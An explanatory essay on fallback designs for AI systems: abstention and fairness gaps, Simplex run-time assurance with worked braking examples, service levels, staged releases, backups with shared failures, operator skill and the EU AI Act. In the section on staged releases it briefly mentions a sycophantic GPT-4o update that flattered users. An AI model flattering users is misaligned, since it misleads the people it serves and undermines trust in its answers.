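Abstention can raise average accuracy and still widen the gap between groups. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) showed this in five datasets of photographs, text and chest X-rays. Models trained on such data often learn shortcuts. The X-ray model was supposed to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom have not been diagnosed yet.

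Abstention raised average accuracy in all five collections. In one, a model judged how two sentences were related. When it abstained on half the cases, accuracy rose from 77% to 95% in the second-worst group but only from 65% to 75% in the worst, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. In a test on hair colour in photographs, abstention lowered accuracy in the worst group.

An invented example shows how abstention can make a group worse off. Of 100 patients with fluid but no tube, the model gets 70 right, 40 of them with low confidence, and 30 wrong, all with high confidence. If it abstains on the 40 low-confidence cases, its accuracy falls from 70% to 50% (30 of the remaining 60), because none of its errors are among the cases removed.

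When Jones and colleagues used a training method that gave all groups similar accuracy from the start, abstention helped every group. To use this method, engineers need to know which group each person in the training data belongs to, and often they don't.

A system may also abstain more often for some groups than for others. Suppose that 800 native speakers and 200 non-native speakers each ask the station robot one question, and it hands 2.5% of the first group's questions and 15% of the second's to the clerks. The clerks get 20 + 30 = 50 questions, the same 5% as before, but non-native speakers make up three fifths of the queue despite being only a fifth of the travellers. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) warns that models tend to be least certain about under-represented groups, and that treating these people differently can raise questions under discrimination law. *What Does It Take to Build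 a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) describes "strategic abstention", in which an institution deliberately defers the people it would rather not serve.

*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* proposes a method that abstains only where the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. For a small group with little data, the method relies on the broader groups its members belong to. This keeps them out of the queue for a clerk, but they may differ from the broader group in the respect that matters. Some travellers may also be better served by waiting two minutes for a clerk who understands their accent, though probably not by waiting an hour.

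### A simple controller in reserve

A moving robot often can't wait for a clerk, so *run-time assurance* gives it a second controller. A capable controller, often a learned one that nobody can fully verify, normally runs the machine. A monitor checks its commands, and a simple, verified controller takes over when necessary. Engineers call the version that switches between two controllers the *Simplex architecture*. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends it for machines with learned parts because testing cannot guarantee that the machines will meet only situations their designers anticipated.

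The "capable controller" can be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A run-time assurance system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up.

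The monitor has to act while the simple controller can still keep the machine safe. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour hasn't crashed yet, as Hobbs and colleagues put it, but it can no longer stop. For a delivery robot whose simple controller only brakes, the stopping distance is:

d = v × t + v² / (2a)

v is the speed, t is the delay before the brakes work, and a is the deceleration. Suppose the robot drives at 2 metres a second, its brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, and they slow it by 2 metres per second squared (all invented numbers). It needs 0.4 + 1 = 1.4 metres. The monitor runs ten times a second, and a bicycle is parked ahead:

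| Distance to the bicycle now | Distance at the next check if the robot keeps going | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 m | 1.7 m | 1.4 m | Learned controller continues |
| 1.7 m | 1.5 m | 1.4 m | Learned controller continues |
| 1.5 m | 1.3 m | 1.4 m | Simple controller brakes |

The robot stops 10 centimetres from the bicycle. At the last check it could still have driven on for a moment without hitting anything, but at the following check it would have been too late to brake. (A real monitor would also allow for the learned controller speeding up.)

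This calculation doesn't depend on how the learned controller works, so engineers can retrain the controller without verifying the braking again. This is a major advantage for a system that changes every few weeks. Hobbs and colleagues still don't regard run-time assurance as a substitute for some confidence in the main controller.

Engineers must also decide when to return control to the learned controller. If the switch happens as soon as braking is no longer urgent, the robot may creep towards a bicycle in its path in a series of jerks. A *latched* switch keeps the simple controller active until some condition holds, for example that the path has been clear for three seconds, though in a crowd this could take hours.

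### What engineers can't verify about people

The guarantee depends on the numbers in the formula. If wet leaves halve the deceleration, the robot needs 2.4 metres to stop, and it hits the bicycle at 1.3 metres a second. If engineers assumed wet leaves everywhere, the robot would brake much too early on dry ground. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes a system that chooses between several verified controllers according to the context, so that the learned controller gets more freedom where conditions allow it.

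People are harder to account for than leaves. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calculates everywhere that other vehicles could reach in the next moments. If any of those places overlap with the area the controlled vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over. The same method works for a child if engineers assume a top speed. If a child might run towards the delivery robot at 2 metres a second, the monitor has to allow for 1.6 metres of the robot's travel and 2.6 metres of the child's, so the robot must start braking when any child is within 4.2 metres. If the robot is moving at only half a metre a second, 1.3 metres is enough, but somebody is nearly always that close on a busy pavement.

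Even then, the guarantee is only that the robot will have stopped by the time the child reaches it, and the child can still run into it. The assumption fails for a cyclist travelling at 5 metres a second or a child who steps out from behind a van. The monitor also has to recognise people, usually with a learned vision model that nobody has verified either. The assumptions can also become wrong after the robot is deployed, because children who discover that it always stops may start running at it.

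Stopping works as a fallback only where standing still is safe. Hobbs and colleagues treat a ground vehicle at rest in a safe location as a safe end state, whereas an aeroplane has to circle. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) says an immediate stop can be dangerous for balancing robots such as humanoids, and for robots that are carrying a load or touching someone.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace advance verification of the backup controller, which lets engineers use a more capable backup than plain braking. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) reports that some recent robots use language models to choose a fallback during operation. One such system treats a fallback as safe if it isn't close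 to a known failure, so it doesn't account for unknown failures.

Protecting each machine separately may not protect the group. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) argues that this applies to the components of a single system because they affect each other. Similarly, each robotaxi in a blackout may avoid a collision by stopping, but the stopped fleet may block the street.

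### Service levels set in advance

Abstention and braking deal with one case or one moment at a time. If disruption lasts all day, an operator can instead put the whole service into a limited mode. This plan for the station robot adds invented triggers to the steps in the first section:

| Level | Starts when | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Full | The timetable is normal | Answers all questions |
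| Limited | More than 10% of trains are cancelled, or staff find more than 10% of checked answers wrong | Gives directions and shows which trains are running, but answers no questions about individual trains |
| Notice only | The network or speech recognition fails | Shows a stored notice that directs people to the counter |
| Off | The evacuation alarm sounds | Moves clear of the exits and switches off |

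Unlike abstention, which only passes work to the staff, limited service can reduce their work. If the list of running trains answers 300 of the 500 questions about the strike, the clerks have 200 left to answer. To stop the robot from switching back and forth, the railway could wait until cancellations have stayed below 3% for an hour before returning it to full service.

Operators usually set targets for how long a service may be unavailable. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026) argues that these targets are not enough for AI, which tends to get worse rather than stop. A robot that answers every question wrongly all day would still meet them. Firms should therefore decide beforehand how inaccurate a service can become before it counts as failed, and switch to the fallback at that point.

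Jensen and colleagues call a system *responsive* if it behaves differently in different conditions without learning anything, and *adaptive* if it changes itself. Service levels make a system responsive. This is an advantage at 5:30 a.m. on the day of a strike, when there are no new data to learn from yet, but somebody must have anticipated the strike.

In *SIGMA* (2026), a simulated traffic controller uses a language model to help set priorities and switches to a simpler mode when the model fails. The controller kept working however often the model failed, but traffic flowed less well as failures became more frequent. The simulated failures were independent of each other. In a real city, many junctions might use the same language model, and an outage could put all of them into the simpler mode for hours.

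### Suspending the service early

The rule for abstention, which compares expected losses, also applies to a whole service. Suppose that suspending a robotaxi fleet for a day causes a loss of 1, and keeping it on the road during a flood causes a loss of 5. The company should then suspend the service when the chance of a flood is above 20%. If it suspends the service whenever forecasters give a 25% chance, three out of four suspensions will be unnecessary, even though the policy is right. A single false alarm, such as a storm that weakens after the company has recalled the cars, is therefore poor evidence against the policy.

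The company and the city may disagree about the threshold. If the company bears only 2 of the 5 units, and bus passengers and people waiting for ambulances bear the rest, its own threshold is 50%. This is a reason for cities to agree on thresholds with companies in advance.

Suspending service also takes time, so the company, like the delivery robot's monitor, has to act while the safe option is still available. If the cars need two hours to get back to the depot, the company has to decide at least two hours before the streets flood.

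### Staged releases and slower retraining

Some changes come from the operator's own updates. In a *staged release*, a new version first goes to a small share of users or machines, and then to more if nothing goes wrong. A *rollback* restores the previous version. Suppose a chatbot has a million conversations a day, an update causes serious harm in one in 10,000 of them, engineers notice after five cases, and a rollback takes a day. If everybody gets the update at once, engineers notice within 72 minutes, but another 100 cases occur during the rollback, for a total of 105. If 1% of users get it first, engineers take five days to notice, but only one more case occurs during the rollback, for a total of six.

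A staged release finds only the problems that engineers measure. OpenAI tried its sycophantic GPT-4o update on a small group first, but the users liked it, so the trial didn't reveal the sycophancy. Similarly, a trial during two quiet weeks doesn't show how a robotaxi will behave in a blackout. Leaving a tenth of a fleet on the old version for a while after a release may help, because a fault in the new version then can't stop every car on the same day.

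A rollback restores the earlier software, but it can't undo what the new version did to people or to the data. The old version may also be less suited to current conditions. For example, a hospital that replaces a faulty sepsis model with last year's version during an epidemic will be relying on an outdated model.

Retraining during a crisis has its own risks. Suppose a railway retrains its robot every month on the last 30 days of questions, and ten of those days fell during a strike. After the strike, the robot may wrongly announce cancellations. Jensen and colleagues note that systems which keep learning can also forget old skills, and then do worse when conditions return to normal. The railway could instead freeze the model, change the robot's answers by hand during the strike, and store the strike data separately for use in the next strike.

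Slower retraining is a compromise. In the sepsis example, one hospital's staff responded so strongly to the alarm that successive models predicted 20%, 0%, 20% and 0%. If the engineers move the model only halfway towards the new data each time, the predictions are 20%, 10%, 9% and 9.1%, and then stay close to 9.1%.

The same caution does harm if staff don't respond to the alarm and an epidemic raises the risk from 20% to 30%. The next model predicts 25% and the one after it 27.5%, while full retraining would have reached 30% at once. The right speed for updating the model depends on whether the change came from outside or from the system, and engineers may not know which in the first weeks of a crisis. A frozen or slowly updated model therefore works best with a limited mode in which people rely on it less.

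### When the fallback fails too

However, a fallback may need the same power, network or staff as the system it replaces. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that redundant parts may share software, communications or a power supply. Suppose a service and its backup each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in 27 years. If half of the service's failures come from power cuts that also disable the backup, both fail about once in 200 days.

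Such a backup is worth having because it halves the number of days without any service. But an operator who assumed that the backup and the main system fail independently would see far more of these days than expected. The last fallback should therefore depend on as little as possible, such as a notice stored on a battery-powered screen or printed on paper. The railway should also test it by switching off the power. A test on a quiet Sunday would show whether the screen works, but not whether two clerks can handle the crowd.

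### Staff who are out of practice

Many fallbacks end with a person taking over. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem with this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper on industrial plants. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to an operator. The operator then has to watch a machine that rarely fails, which people do badly, and take over when something unusual happens. Taking over requires more skill than normal operation, but skills fade without practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which need the fewest interventions, may need the most investment in operator training.

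Suppose the station has five clerks. When the robot hands over 50 questions a day, each clerk gets ten. If a better robot hands over only five, each clerk gets one a day, but 100 on the day of the strike. The railway could send the clerks another 50 randomly chosen ordinary questions each day. This would take 100 minutes of their time and also produce the checked answers a monitor needs.

A robotaxi company's remote assistants answer routine requests all day but may never have dealt with a city-wide blackout, so they also need crisis exercises. They need authority and current information too, just as a station clerk has to know which trains are running to help passengers.

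A more thorough solution is to reverse the roles. The F-16 pilots fly the aircraft themselves, and the machine intervenes only in an emergency. A sepsis alarm can work similarly if nurses and doctors keep looking for sepsis without it. This keeps people in practice but gives up most of the labour savings, which are often the reason for buying the machine.

### People with no alternative

The third objection is that withdrawing a public service harms the people who depend on it. Averaging the harm from a handover or suspension can hide large differences between people. When a robotaxi service stops, most passengers may wait 20 minutes for a bus, while a blind passenger who relied on the robotaxi to get to hospital may miss an appointment.

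This cost also tends to grow after the system arrives. In its first month, the station robot works alongside ten clerks, who can easily take over if it is switched off. If the railway then saves wages by cutting the ten clerks to two, it loses most of its fallback, and the cost of a handover might rise from 0.2 to 0.6. The cost rule would then lower the threshold from 80% to 40%, so the railway should let the same robot answer much more doubtful questions than before.

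An unreliable service may still need to stop, since wrong information during a strike also does the most harm to people who can't look up the right answer elsewhere. An operator can make a shutdown or restriction less harmful by keeping a minimum service for the people who need it most. The railway could reserve one clerk for travellers who can't use the robot's screen, and a robotaxi company could pay for ordinary taxis for passengers with medical appointments. A city could make this minimum service a condition of the permit while the alternatives still exist.

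### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for *high-risk* AI systems, including those that decide on access to essential public services and those that serve as safety components in products such as medical devices. A robot that only tells travellers their train times is probably not high-risk.

The main provision on robustness, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people. Providers may achieve this through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans", so the article does not always require a backup plan.

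If a system keeps learning after it goes on the market, its developers must eliminate or reduce "as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. The text is unclear on whether this requirement covers a model that engineers retrain once a year. A narrow reading would also exclude a policing forecast whose settings never change, even though patrols affect the crime records it uses.

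*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that such general duties need detailed standards suited to each context. Researchers have begun to suggest what inspectors could check. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists stress tests, monitoring for drift, redundant components and a mechanism for transferring control to a person. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) proposes questions about hiring software, such as what data it learns from after deployment and who verifies that backups can be restored. Inspectors would also need to ask how many cases staff can take at once, because a station with one clerk would pass a check for a transfer mechanism even if the clerk couldn't handle every case transferred.

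Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after sale. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check that the system still meets the requirements. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) requires the Commission to publish guidance on monitoring plans by 2 September 2027.

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed Article 15 and the other main requirements because technical standards and national authorities were not ready:

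| Systems | Date of application |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses such as law enforcement, hiring and access to public services | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date come under the rules only if their design changes significantly. A hospital alarm whose design stays the same could therefore remain exempt for years, unless it is intended for a public authority.

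White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. The monitoring duty in Article 72 is in a different chapter, but Chapter III contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so the duty will probably have little practical effect before those rules apply.

Many robots will follow a separate route because the regulation took machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime. According to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, the Commission must instead add matching requirements, including those on robustness and monitoring after sale, to the EU's machinery rules, and these requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.
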